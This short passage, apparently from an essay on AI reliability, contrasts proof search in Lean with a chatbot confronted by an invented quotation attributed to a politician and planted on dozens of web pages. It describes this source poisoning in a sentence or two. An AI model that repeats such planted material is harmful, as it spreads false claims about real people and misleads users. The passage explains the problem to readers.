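Most of the answers are favourable for a model searching for a proof with Lean. They are much less favourable for a chatbot dealing with an invented quotation, attributed to a politician, that appears only on dozens of planted pages. A more intelligent chatbot might notice that the pages resemble one another and decline to repeat the quotation, but it could not learn from those pages alone what the politician really said.
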